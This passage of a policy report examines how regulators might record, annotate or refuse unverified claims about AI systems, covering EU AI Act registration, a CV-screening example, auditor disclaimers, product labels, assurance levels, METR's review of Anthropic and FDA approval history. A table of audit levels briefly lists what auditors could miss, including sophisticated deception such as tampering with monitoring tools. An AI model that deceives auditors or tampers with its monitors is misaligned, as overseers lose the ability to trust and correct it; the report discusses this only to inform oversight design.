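On 19 November 2025, before anyone had to use this register, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would have removed the duty to register systems that providers had judged not to be high-risk. Providers would still have had to document their reasoning and show it to authorities on request.

The proposal made some sense, because registering a system that only detects duplicate forms costs money and protects nobody. But authorities can request a document only if they know the system exists, so a provider with a doubtful claim would have had little reason to expect a request. The people affected could not have found out that the provider was relying on the exemption.

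The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected. The European Parliament and the Council both restored the registration duty in their versions of the law, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted during the negotiations. The final text, which took effect on 27 July 2026, kept the duty. Its preamble calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

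The legislators did simplify the entry, however. Providers no longer have to list the member states where they sell the system or briefly summarize their grounds for considering it not high-risk. The European Union describes the change as more proportionate and notes that authorities can still obtain the full assessment.

Deleting the summary was probably a mistake. A public annotation is supposed to show why a claim was accepted, and the entry now gives only a category. Writing two or three sentences would have taken a provider little effort, since it must already document the full argument. Those sentences would also have given journalists, competitors and rejected job applicants a specific statement to test. Without the list of countries, a national authority may not be able to tell from the register which systems are on sale in its market.

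### Challenges and fines

Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, and authorities can also use the database to choose systems to check. Under Article 80, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system declared not high-risk is in fact high-risk must evaluate it against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If the provider was wrong, the authority orders it to comply with the high-risk rules and sets the deadline. If the provider does not act, the authority can restrict, withdraw or recall the system.

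The provider also faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Article 80 does not prescribe a fine for an honest mistake that the provider corrects in time. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have treated honest errors in much the same way. The provider must document its reasoning before the sale, which helps to distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate misclassification. A provider that recorded a flimsy argument, or none, will find it harder to claim later that its mistake was honest.

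For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €2 billion in turnover could owe up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

A separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but only if the company gave it in reply to a request from an authority or a notified body. A false entry in the register is therefore not covered. If an authority asks the provider to send its assessment and confirm the entry, however, the provider can be fined for repeating the false statement, even if the authority has not tested anything. A regulator with few staff could send such requests to a random sample of providers, which would also give it a better estimate of the error rate than inspecting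 suspect goods.

The list of breaches that carry the 3% maximum does not include failure to register under Article 49(2). Member states may set their own penalties for this, so the risk of not registering could vary by country. None of this has been tested in practice, because the classification rules apply only from December 2027.

### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a software company with 120 employees and €40 million in turnover sells a tool for handling job applications. Recruitment is on the Annex III list. The company decides that its tool performs a narrow procedural task, writes this down, registers the tool and begins selling it in January 2028.

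Whether the claim is right depends on what the tool does. A version that converts CVs into a standard table, files each one under the vacancy the applicant chose and detects duplicates should qualify. The European Commission gives very similar examples of narrow procedural tasks, including a system that sorts university applications by the level of study applied for. In recruitment, it says that classifying degrees into standard categories, without giving them any weight, may count as a preparatory task.

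Then the company adds a feature that labels each applicant a "high fit" or "low fit" for the job. The draft guidelines clearly classify tools that score, rank or sort applicants by fit as high-risk. A tool that assesses a person's suitability from their CV is also likely to involve profiling, which rules out the exemption whatever else the tool does.

Under the guidelines, a system evaluates candidates if it appreciably influences the decision, for example by giving some applicants priority, even if a recruiter reads every application and makes the decision. The guidelines also assess modules that work together as a single system, so the company cannot sell the filing tool and the scoring tool separately and claim the exemption for one of them. According to Paul, Weiss, a clause in the terms of service forbidding customers to use the scores for hiring would not be enough either if the company's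 marketing or documentation suggested that they could be used that way.

The public entry could look the same for both versions. It would name the company and the tool, give a purpose such as "organising job applications" and the words "narrow procedural task", and show that the tool is on the market. An applicant who suspected that software had rejected her would learn from the entry only that the company claimed the exemption. Under the original rules, she would also have seen a summary such as "the tool files applications by vacancy and assigns no scores". If a recruiter had mentioned her score, she would have known that it contradicted the summary.

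She can still complain to her national authority, which can ask for the company's assessment and test the product. An inspector with an ordinary account could upload a few invented CVs and look for labels or scores. A hidden ranking would take longer to find, but the inspector could upload the same CVs in different orders, change one detail at a time and see whether the results changed.

If the company had honestly misread the rules, under Article 80 it could avoid a fine by removing the labels or bringing the tool into compliance by the authority's deadline. If it had misclassified the tool on purpose, the maximum fine would be 3% of turnover, or €1.2 million, because the lower figure applies to a company of this size. Giving the authority a false answer could cost up to another €400,000.

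Thus no one had verified the company's claim, but an authority could do so within days, using the access any customer has. So it is reasonable to let the company sell first and be checked later, especially since the rules allow a wrong classification to be corrected, although a correction will not give a rejected applicant the job. This arrangement would work much less well for the claim that a model cannot help with a weapon, because no inspector could settle that by trying the product.

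### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

For the most capable general-purpose models, the AI Act handles a developer's claim of harmlessness very differently. These models fall under a separate chapter of the act, with no CE mark and no declaration of conformity. A model that the act classes as posing "systemic risk" carries extra duties: its provider must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Article 52 allows a provider to argue that its model should not be in this class:

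1. If training used more than 10^25 operations, the act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the class.
2. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will.
3. With the notification, the provider may submit arguments that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk.
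4. If the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated" and the provider has not demonstrated its claim, the Commission must reject them, and the model stays in the class.

Because the provider bears the burden of proof, this counts as refusal as this report defines it. But the Commission refuses only an exemption from duties. The provider can still release the model, whereas some US proposals would make it prove safety first. A wrong refusal therefore does much less harm than a blocked launch would, because the provider of a harmless model loses only the time and money spent on the extra duties. A demanding standard of proof is thus easier to defend, even for claims that may be true but that nobody can yet prove.

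The act does not define "sufficiently substantiated". A run of failed tests would leave all the doubts that Barnett and Thiergart described. A provider might do better by comparing its model with the most advanced ones, because the act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed theirs. A provider that had used a great deal of computing power inefficiently could show a measurable gap if its model was well behind the leaders on every relevant benchmark. That gap resembles the margin of safety that Clymer and colleagues wanted. The comparison would not help providers whose models are among the best, which are the models that matter most.

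The Commission can also place a model in the class on its own initiative, or after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. After six months, the provider may ask the Commission to reconsider, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The list need not include providers' arguments against classification, whether the Commission rejected them or accepted them and left the model off the list. Publishing a summary of each accepted argument would let outside experts challenge it, and would matter more than a similar summary for a CV filing tool.

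### What the AI Office can now do

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if it lacks enough information to judge compliance or is investigating systemic risks. It may request access to the model through its API or "further appropriate technical means", including the source code. That wording seems broad enough to cover a version without safety training, but it does not mention one.

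This power could let the Office verify some claims that it otherwise could not. If the developer in the opening example said that its model had failed the weapons tests even without its safeguards, the Office could ask to repeat them. The Office would still need people able to run the tests, and Article 92 does not require the developer to wait for the result before release.

If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can tell the provider to reduce the risk. Where necessary and appropriate, it can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

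Providers that intentionally or negligently break the rules, refuse access, or supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's act. Because negligence is enough, a developer that carelessly left the engineer's two successes out of its answer could be fined even if nobody meant to deceive, whereas a perjury charge would fail.

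The July amendments also gave the Office sole supervision of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a frontier developer sold the CV tool, the Office would usually handle the complaint instead of a national authority. For these systems, the Office can inspect premises, order a company to preserve its data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. It must publish its decisions on fines and binding commitments.

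Paul, Weiss mention the Commission's formal investigation into sexualised images made with X's Grok tool, but that investigation opened in January 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, so it is not an example of these powers in use. The first uses of the new powers may be hard for outsiders to see, because the Office can begin with a "structured dialogue", asking the provider about its internal tests and safeguards before making any formal request for access.

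## Publicly marking a claim as unverified

The EU's register of self-exempted AI systems shows a provider's claim without a warning that nobody has checked it. A public annotation is meant to provide that warning and the reasons for it. Regulators in other fields have tried several versions of this, with mixed results.

### What an entry should contain

A reader can't tell from the word "unverified" alone whether the regulator spent months on the claim without settling it or never examined it. An informative entry includes the exact wording of the claim, who made it, what the regulator did and did not check, and why it stopped there. It also includes the date when the acceptance expires and the events that would reopen the question sooner.

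An entry for the model in the opening example might look like this. The company, dates and numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Accepted without verification. The regulator has not approved this model or found it safe. |
| Claim | "After reasonable inquiry, we believe that Model M cannot give meaningful help with a biological weapon." The company attached a list of all its tests for this ability, with the results. |
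| Made by | The chief executive and the head of testing of Company C, under penalty of perjury, on 1 March 2027 |
| Version | The weights with the fingerprint on file, and the safeguards in use on 1 March 2027 |
| Checked | Both officers signed and answered every question on the form. The regulator sent 200 weapons-related requests from a customer account, and the model refused them all. (This tests the safeguards, not the claim.) |
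| Not checked | What the model can do without its safeguards; whether the list of tests is complete; whether those tests would reveal the ability |
| Why not | Company C did not supply a version without safeguards. The regulator has no staff who could design the experiment. Experts have not agreed on a test that would settle the question. |
| Lapses | On 1 September 2027, or sooner if Company C changes the weights, relaxes the safeguards, gives the model new tools or publishes the weights |
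| Reopens | If anyone brings the regulator a working demonstration, evidence of an undisclosed test or a report of serious misuse, or if experts agree on a test |

The "Why not" row is probably the most useful because the three reasons it lists have different remedies. Company C could quickly supply the missing version of its model, but it cannot make experts agree. If a competitor's entry shows that the competitor supplied the equivalent version of its own model, readers can ask why Company C did not.

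The "Lapses" row follows Brundage and colleagues' suggestion that every certificate list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes. They concede that nobody has yet agreed how large a change to an AI model should make a certificate lapse. The fixed date limits the damage if a developer makes many small changes and reports none.

### How auditors decline to give an opinion

Company auditors sometimes finish their work without enough evidence to judge the accounts. *AS 3105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board Congress created after Enron to oversee auditors, covers what they must then write. An auditor who is satisfied except on a particular matter gives a qualified opinion. One who concludes that the accounts are wrong gives an adverse opinion, and one who cannot tell issues a disclaimer stating that the auditor expresses no opinion.

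The standard requires a qualified opinion to contain "except" or "exception", because the board considers phrases such as "subject to" too weak. The auditor must also relate the exception to the accounts, by referring to the corrections that might have proved necessary if the missing evidence had been available. It is unacceptable to write "except for the limits on our audit". By the same rule, a regulator that writes "testing was limited" should add that the model may therefore have the ability its developer denies.

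The auditor, not the client, must describe what the audit covered. If the client imposed a significant restriction, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. The standard also distinguishes between matters that only future events can settle and matters for which good evidence exists, or once did, but the auditor could not get it. A clean opinion may still be appropriate when the matter depends on future events, if the available evidence supports management's estimate. An AI regulator could draw a similar distinction between a test that nobody has invented and a test result that the developer withheld.

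In the PCAOB's earlier model disclaimer, written for a company that had not counted its inventory, the auditor left out the usual paragraph describing an audit, because an account of the work done could overshadow the statement that it was not enough. The 200 refusals in the sample entry carry the same risk. A hurried reader could take them as support for the claim, so the entry includes the remark in brackets.

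An auditor's disclaimer of opinion also puts pressure on a listed company because the SEC does not accept annual accounts that carry one. The company therefore has a strong reason to give the auditor the records it needs. A regulator that marks an AI claim as unverified but lets the release go ahead gives up most of that pressure. The accounting precedent is good evidence on how to write an annotation but weak evidence that an annotation alone would make a developer cooperate.

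### Labels that companies must carry

Dietary supplements are much closer to the second response, because the product goes on sale with its claim unchecked. Since 1994, US law has allowed makers to state that a supplement supports some function of the body without asking the FDA first. The maker must have evidence for the statement and notify the agency within 30 days of first using it. It must also print a disclaimer that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not meant to "diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any disease". If a maker claims that its supplement treats a disease, the FDA may regard the product as an unapproved drug, according to the Congressional Research Service.

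This disclaimer lacks nearly everything in the sample entry. Its wording is the same for a vitamin with decades of research behind it and a powder launched last month. It gives no reason for the lack of evaluation and never expires. It may also become harder to notice. Pharmacy Times reported that the head of the FDA's food division had told companies the agency was considering relaxing the rule requiring them to repeat the disclaimer across a package. The health department maintained that the disclaimer would be no harder to find, but former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb thought companies could make it less noticeable, according to HealthDay.

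A second American label did mark the answer as unknown. In 2010, Congress told the SEC to make listed companies report on tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold that might have financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Smelters mix metal from many mines, so many manufacturers could not trace the metal they used. The SEC's 2012 rule therefore let a company describe a product as "DRC conflict undeterminable". The company still had to investigate and explain its efforts, but did not need an outside audit of them.

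The SEC allowed this answer for only two years, or four for smaller companies. After that, a company that still could not trace its minerals would have had to state that its product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". This was a clever design because it let companies admit ignorance at first but gave them a reason to trace their minerals before the deadline.

The labeling requirement was never fully tested in practice. Business groups sued, and in 2014 a federal appeals court held that the compulsory "not been found" statement violated companies' freedom of speech by making them "confess blood on [their] hands". The court left in place the duty to investigate and report, and it reaffirmed its decision in 2015. After the 2014 ruling, SEC staff announced that companies need not use any of the labels, including "undeterminable".

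The case shows why it matters who writes the flag. US courts are more willing to let the government compel a statement if it is purely factual and uncontroversial. "No authority has verified this developer's safety claim" is factual, but a developer could argue, much as the manufacturers did, that printing it beside the product implies danger. A regulator avoids most of that dispute by publishing the flag in its own register, under its own name, because the constitutional rule limits the government's power to compel companies to speak and only rarely restricts the government's own speech. A developer could still challenge an inaccurate entry on other grounds.

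A register is also easier to correct than thousands of labels, but few customers will look at it. A law could require the developer to link to the entry from the model's product page. This requirement would compel much less speech than a warning and would probably be easier to defend in court.

### Food ingredients with no entry at all

The alternative to an imperfect label may be no public record. A US food company does not need FDA approval for an ingredient that qualified experts generally recognise as safe. The company can make that judgment itself, using experts it has chosen, and it does not have to notify anyone. The Pew Charitable Trusts estimated in 2013 that companies had made about 1,000 such decisions without telling the FDA.

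In 2022, for example, hundreds of people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish that contained tara flour, a protein-rich powder from the seeds of a South American tree. More than 100 went to hospital. Investigators suspected the flour but did not prove that it was the cause. The FDA had received no notice about the ingredient and began its assessment only after people had fallen ill. In 2024 it concluded that tara flour did not meet the standard for ingredients "generally recognized as safe". If a public entry had marked the safety claim as unverified, the FDA or an outside toxicologist could have asked for the evidence before anyone ate the flour, though the entry itself would not have made the flour safer.

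In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore ending companies' private approval of food ingredients. Companies would instead have to notify the agency publicly and supply safety data before using a new ingredient. The federal regulatory agenda published that September listed a proposed rule to make the notices mandatory. Many people ignore the warning on supplement claims, and until such a rule takes effect, the public will often have no information about a new food ingredient.

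For AI, the comparison makes a modest case for annotation. Even a register that ordinary people never open gives an expert somewhere to start.

### How readers respond to a warning

The evidence on supplement disclaimers is discouraging. Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of these disclaimers in *Health Affairs* in 2015. In the experiments, people randomly assigned to see a product with the disclaimer thought much the same of it as people who saw it without one, according to the Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*. Many people did not notice the disclaimer, and some who read it still believed that the FDA had evaluated the product.

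In the largest survey the review covered, of 3,500 adults, 48.8% of supplement users and 45% of non-users wrongly agreed that a government agency must approve the effectiveness of products such as herbal remedies and appetite suppressants before anyone can sell them. People who believe this may well read any official wording as a sign of approval. MM+M, a trade publication on medical marketing, reported that many consumers dismissed the disclaimer as a company's protection against lawsuits. By contrast, telling people that the FDA had approved a product did make them think it was safer.

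The studies therefore support the objection that people can mistake an official flag for approval. But they tested a poor flag, which was in small print, used the same words on every supplement bottle and gave no reasons. They also tested shoppers, and nobody has shown that an insurer's analyst would misread the sample entry in the same way. Putting the status first and stating outright that the regulator has not found the model safe should help, though the supplement wording is also fairly plain and many people still misread it.

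A flag can also change how people see items without one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 people a mix of true and false news headlines. Some participants saw no warnings, and others saw warnings on some of the false headlines. The warnings made those headlines seem somewhat less accurate, but the false headlines without a warning seemed more accurate than they did to the participants who saw no warnings.

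In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. With no warnings, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When some false headlines carried a "false" stamp, people would consider sharing only 16.1% of the stamped ones but 36.2% of the unstamped ones. That increase disappeared in the group that also saw some true headlines marked as verified, where people would consider sharing 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines.

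David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the readers' inference was "perfectly rational", because a headline without a warning might have passed a check or never been checked. The same ambiguity could arise in a register of AI claims. Suppose it lists 100 claims, of which the regulator has verified 20, marked 30 as unverified and not yet examined 50. If only the 30 carry a mark, a reader sees 70 unmarked claims and may assume that all of them passed, though the regulator has checked only 20 of them. If one in ten unexamined claims is false, five of the 70 are false, and the reader cannot tell which.

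The experiments suggest an easy remedy, which is to label every entry as verified, accepted without verification, or not yet examined. A register that listed only unverified claims could make a developer that filed nothing look better than one that filed honestly, so the register should also include developers that owed the regulator a statement and did not provide one.

### Readers who can act on the entry

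For the most serious risks, the general public is an important audience politically but can do little with an individual entry. A shopper who reads the disclaimer on a supplement can decide not to buy it, but people can't protect themselves from a biological weapon by choosing not to use a model that might help someone make it.

Business buyers have more power because they can refuse to sign a contract until they see the test results, but their interests are narrower than the public's. A bank that wants a coding assistant will care whether the model leaks customer data, and has little commercial reason to ask whether it could help someone grow a virus. An entry about cyberattack capabilities might influence the bank more.

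Insurers would care about both if they covered the developer's liability. An insurer could charge Company C more for withholding a version of its model, or make access a condition of cover. But an insurer that excludes every loss involving AI has no reason to distinguish one entry from another. US insurers have been asking regulators to let them exclude AI risks, according to Brundage and colleagues, who want governments to settle those requests quickly.

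In court, a register entry establishes what the developer claimed, about which version, and when. But the developer may also cite the entry to argue that its claim must have been reasonable because the regulator accepted it. A legislature that creates such a register should specify that acceptance is not evidence that a claim is true.

Other regulators may be the most useful readers. An agency that cannot test Model M without its safeguards could use the "Why not" row to alert one that can, such as the EU's AI Office, which has the power to request further access. An agency with its own biology laboratory might take on the second problem. Regulators could share this information privately, but publication also lets researchers and agencies in other countries see what remains unverified without having to be invited.

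These readers know the field, so the body of an entry can be technical, but the first line has to be plain enough for anyone else who comes across it.

### Degrees of verification

Most claims that a frontier model lacks a dangerous capability are currently hard to verify, so a regulator that uses a yes-or-no flag may end up attaching it to almost every model. Readers would then learn little from the flag about any one model. A similar problem arose with conflict minerals reporting, where the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 67% of the companies that filed reports in 2014 could not determine where their minerals came from.

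A graded scale would convey more information than a single "unverified" label. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for outside audits, based mainly on how much the auditor still has to rely on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditor works from | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks of testing from outside, and company statements taken largely at face value | Abilities that need skilled prompting, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
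| 2, moderate | Months of work with internal documents, interviews and models without safeguards | Problems outside the sampled areas, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Continuous access over several years to every model and decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

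They give only loose estimates of the costs. In January 2026 they recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 was very difficult at that point and level 4 was infeasible. They also imagined a public tracker, which would be a graded version of the register. It would show each company's policies, its lead auditor and the latest conclusions, and a supervisory body would update it after material changes.

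Under this scheme, Company C's claim would not reach even level 1, because no outside auditor has looked at it. If Company C paid for a three-week audit, the entry could report that the auditor had tested the model from outside and found no evidence of the ability. Readers would know roughly how much to trust that finding, especially if the entry repeated the list of what an auditor at that level can miss.

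The levels measure how much the auditor saw and how little it had to trust the company. For absence claims, a higher level therefore solves the problem of access but does much less about the lack of an agreed test. An auditor with years of unrestricted access to Model M might still be unable to show that the model cannot help with a weapon, but a reader who saw "high assurance" beside the claim could easily think the auditor had shown it. An entry should therefore grade how independent the evidence is separately from how well it supports the conclusion. Seth and Sankarapu's point about fragile claims was that highly independent evidence can still support a conclusion poorly.

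### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A recent assessment shows what an entry between "verified" and "unverified" might look like. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

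METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate. Readers cannot retrace most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR wrote that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

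But METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR's willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

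This annotation is much better than a flag because a reader who cannot check the conclusion still learns who checked it, what they saw, who withheld the rest, and what might have biased the checkers. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

The access also produced a finding that outsiders could not have reached. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

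METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

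If a regulator had marked the August statement "unverified", the mark would have been accurate, but it would not have revealed any of this. Someone had to read the private version to find it. Where a confidential check is possible, a regulator should do the check and report its result in the annotation.

The redactions are harder to judge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published three weeks before METR's findings, explained that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could be useful to malicious actors, so the company wants evaluators to see the information and publish their conclusions. That is a fair reason for withholding some details, but the company making the claim should not have the final say on which ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators should sometimes receive the full report, the auditor should attest that the public summary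 is fair, and an arbitrator should settle disputes over redactions. A regulator's entry could then record that its staff had read the missing pages, which readers of METR's assessment cannot know.

### Blame, and help for attackers

An annotation protects the regulator as well as the public. If someone later uses Model M to help make a weapon, the regulator can point out that it warned everyone. Writing the warning takes an afternoon, whereas even a level 1 audit might cost $300,000, so an agency with a small budget will be tempted to annotate claims it could have checked.

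The "Not checked" and "Why not" rows partly counter this, because they also publicly list what the agency left undone. A legislature could go further by borrowing the time limit from the conflict minerals rule. The agency might accept Company C's claim once without receiving a version of the model that lacks safeguards, but renew the acceptance in September only if Company C had supplied one. The agency would also have to report what it had done since March to hire biologists or commission a test. Without such a limit, the annotation could become permanent, as it has for supplements.

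The last objection is that a public list of unchecked abilities shows attackers where to look. The sample entry gives them little help, because anyone planning to misuse Model M would already assume that it might be more capable without its safeguards. A list of the specific attack methods that the testers never tried would be much more useful to them, so it belongs in a confidential annex.

Waiting to disclose a gap until the developer has fixed it can also help. SecureBio's finding about DNA screening, for example, became public after OpenAI had corrected the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra. Announcing it earlier would have alerted attackers to a weakness they could still use. If the developer has published the model's weights, no correction will reach every copy, so a regulator has much more reason to keep the details of a gap confidential.

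## Refusing a claim until it is proved

An annotation warns people about an unchecked model but leaves the model on sale. A regulator that considers a warning too weak can refuse the claim and keep the model off the market until the developer proves it. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. If the claim is false, the harm may be very large and nobody may be able to undo it.
2. The developer knows the model best and can produce evidence about it more cheaply than anyone else.
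3. A refusal gives the developer a strong reason to produce that evidence.
4. If the refusal was a mistake, the regulator can reverse it later.

### How well the premises hold for AI

The worry about irreversible harm is justified for a biological weapon, which could kill thousands of people, and for any dangerous model whose weights the developer wants to publish. It is much less justified for many other claims that a regulator can't check in time. A faulty hiring tool does real damage, but an authority can order its maker to stop after a few months.

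Developers know their own models best, because they have the version without safeguards, the test logs and the engineers who ran the tests. But the government may know more about weapons. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) recommends that reviewers consult the intelligence agencies, whose classified information could affect whether a model is safe to release. A developer will struggle to prove that its model is useless to a weapons programme if officials can't disclose what such programmes lack.

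Refusing a claim can produce evidence only if someone knows how to get it. The SEC can reject accounts that carry an auditor's disclaimer because the auditor can count the stock once the company opens the warehouse. Similarly, if the developer in the opening example is withholding the version of its model without safeguards, a refusal might get the regulator that version within days. But a refusal can't make experts agree on a test, or make failed attempts to find a danger prove that there is none. A regulator that insists on such proof has in effect banned the model, whether or not it is harmless. A developer facing an impossible demand may also lobby against the rule, launch in another country or keep the model for its own research, where it could still cause harm.

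Reversing a refusal restores the developer's sales but not what the public lost in the meantime. If the model would have helped hospitals repair their software, reversing the refusal does not undo the break-ins that happened during the delay. Refusal also prevents less harm if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere.

Suppose that delaying a model for six months costs the public $2 billion in lost benefits, and that a false claim would lead to $100 billion of harm over the same period. If attackers could do half of that harm with other models, refusal would prevent the other $50 billion, so it would be worth its cost if the chance that the claim is false exceeded 2/50, or 4%. If attackers could do 90% of the harm with other models, the threshold would rise to 2/10, or 20%. These numbers are invented, and a regulator would have trouble estimating the real ones, but a large potential harm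 does not by itself justify refusal.

### How the FDA came to refuse by default

The FDA lets dietary supplements carry claims it has not evaluated, but since 1938 companies have had to apply to the agency before selling a new drug. At first, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so silence counted as permission, as it does for the developer in the opening example.

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the review period. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States.

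Kelsey held the drug back because the company had not shown that it was safe, not because she had predicted the birth defects. Putting the burden of proof on the maker lets a regulator stop a dangerous product without knowing what the danger is. An AI regulator that had to identify the danger first would miss any route to harm that its staff had not imagined, which is one of the gaps Barnett and Thiergart found in tests of AI models.

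In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required makers to show that a drug works as well as that it is safe. They must supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the law defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. In outline, a company now does the following:

1. It tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then notifies the FDA that it wants to test it on people. The agency has 30 days to object.
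2. It runs small trials to find a safe dose, then larger ones that usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. It normally discusses the design of the main trials with the FDA in advance, including which result would count as success.
3. It submits the results, with data on individual patients and details of how it makes the drug, and usually pays a fee of more than $4 million.
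4. FDA staff reanalyse the data and may inspect the factory and the trial sites. They usually aim to decide within about a year.
5. The FDA approves the drug for stated uses, or sends a letter listing what is missing.

Agreeing the trial design in advance does the most to make refusal fair. The company knows what it must prove before it spends money on the trial, and it can't easily pick a more flattering measure afterwards.

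The system has drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and that patients had lost more than they gained. Other economists blamed part of the fall on rising research costs and a shortage of good ideas. Officials may also be too cautious, because newspapers report on the victims of a bad drug, while people who died waiting for a good one usually can't be identified.

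### Approving now and proving later

The FDA has allowed a compromise since 1992, when AIDS patients were dying before companies could finish trials. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious illness based on an indirect measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm that patients do better.

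The trials required after accelerated approval often do not confirm that a drug benefits patients. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (*JAMA*, 2024) found that of the 46 accelerated approvals granted to cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, only 20 (43%) had led to a confirmed improvement in survival or quality of life after more than five years. Yet the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, while companies had withdrawn ten and seven remained unresolved. The FDA had therefore granted at least nine regular approvals without a confirmed benefit of either kind, often because the drug slowed tumour growth. Some of these drugs may still help patients live longer.

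Withdrawal can also be slow. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. In 2019 a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found that the drug neither reduced premature births nor improved the babies' health. FDA staff proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal. Makena stayed on sale until the agency withdrew approval in April 2023, about four years after the trial failed.

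Congress reformed the procedure in December 2022. The FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval. Companies must report progress about every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs whose trials fail or never finish.

An AI regulator could copy all these rules, but it would have no equivalent of the confirmatory trial, in which researchers compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not. If nobody misuses a model in the six months after release, that could be because the model lacks the capability or because no competent attacker tried.

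### Comparing a device with an older one

Most medical devices that need FDA review go through an easier process than drugs, called 510(k) clearance. The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, usually without a clinical trial. The submitter must sign a statement that, to the best of their knowledge, they believe all the information in the submission is truthful and accurate and no material fact has been omitted. An officer who left out the engineer's two successes could not honestly sign such a statement about an AI model.

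The comparison is less reliable than the signature, because small differences accumulate. In 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, an all-metal artificial hip. Its maker, DePuy, recalled it worldwide in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain of comparisons behind the hip in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013 and found more than 90 earlier devices, going back over five decades. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have had the same weakness, because it let one model's safety determination serve as the benchmark for the next. The risk is probably greater for AI, because successive models can differ far more than successive hip designs.

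### What a drug regulator can test

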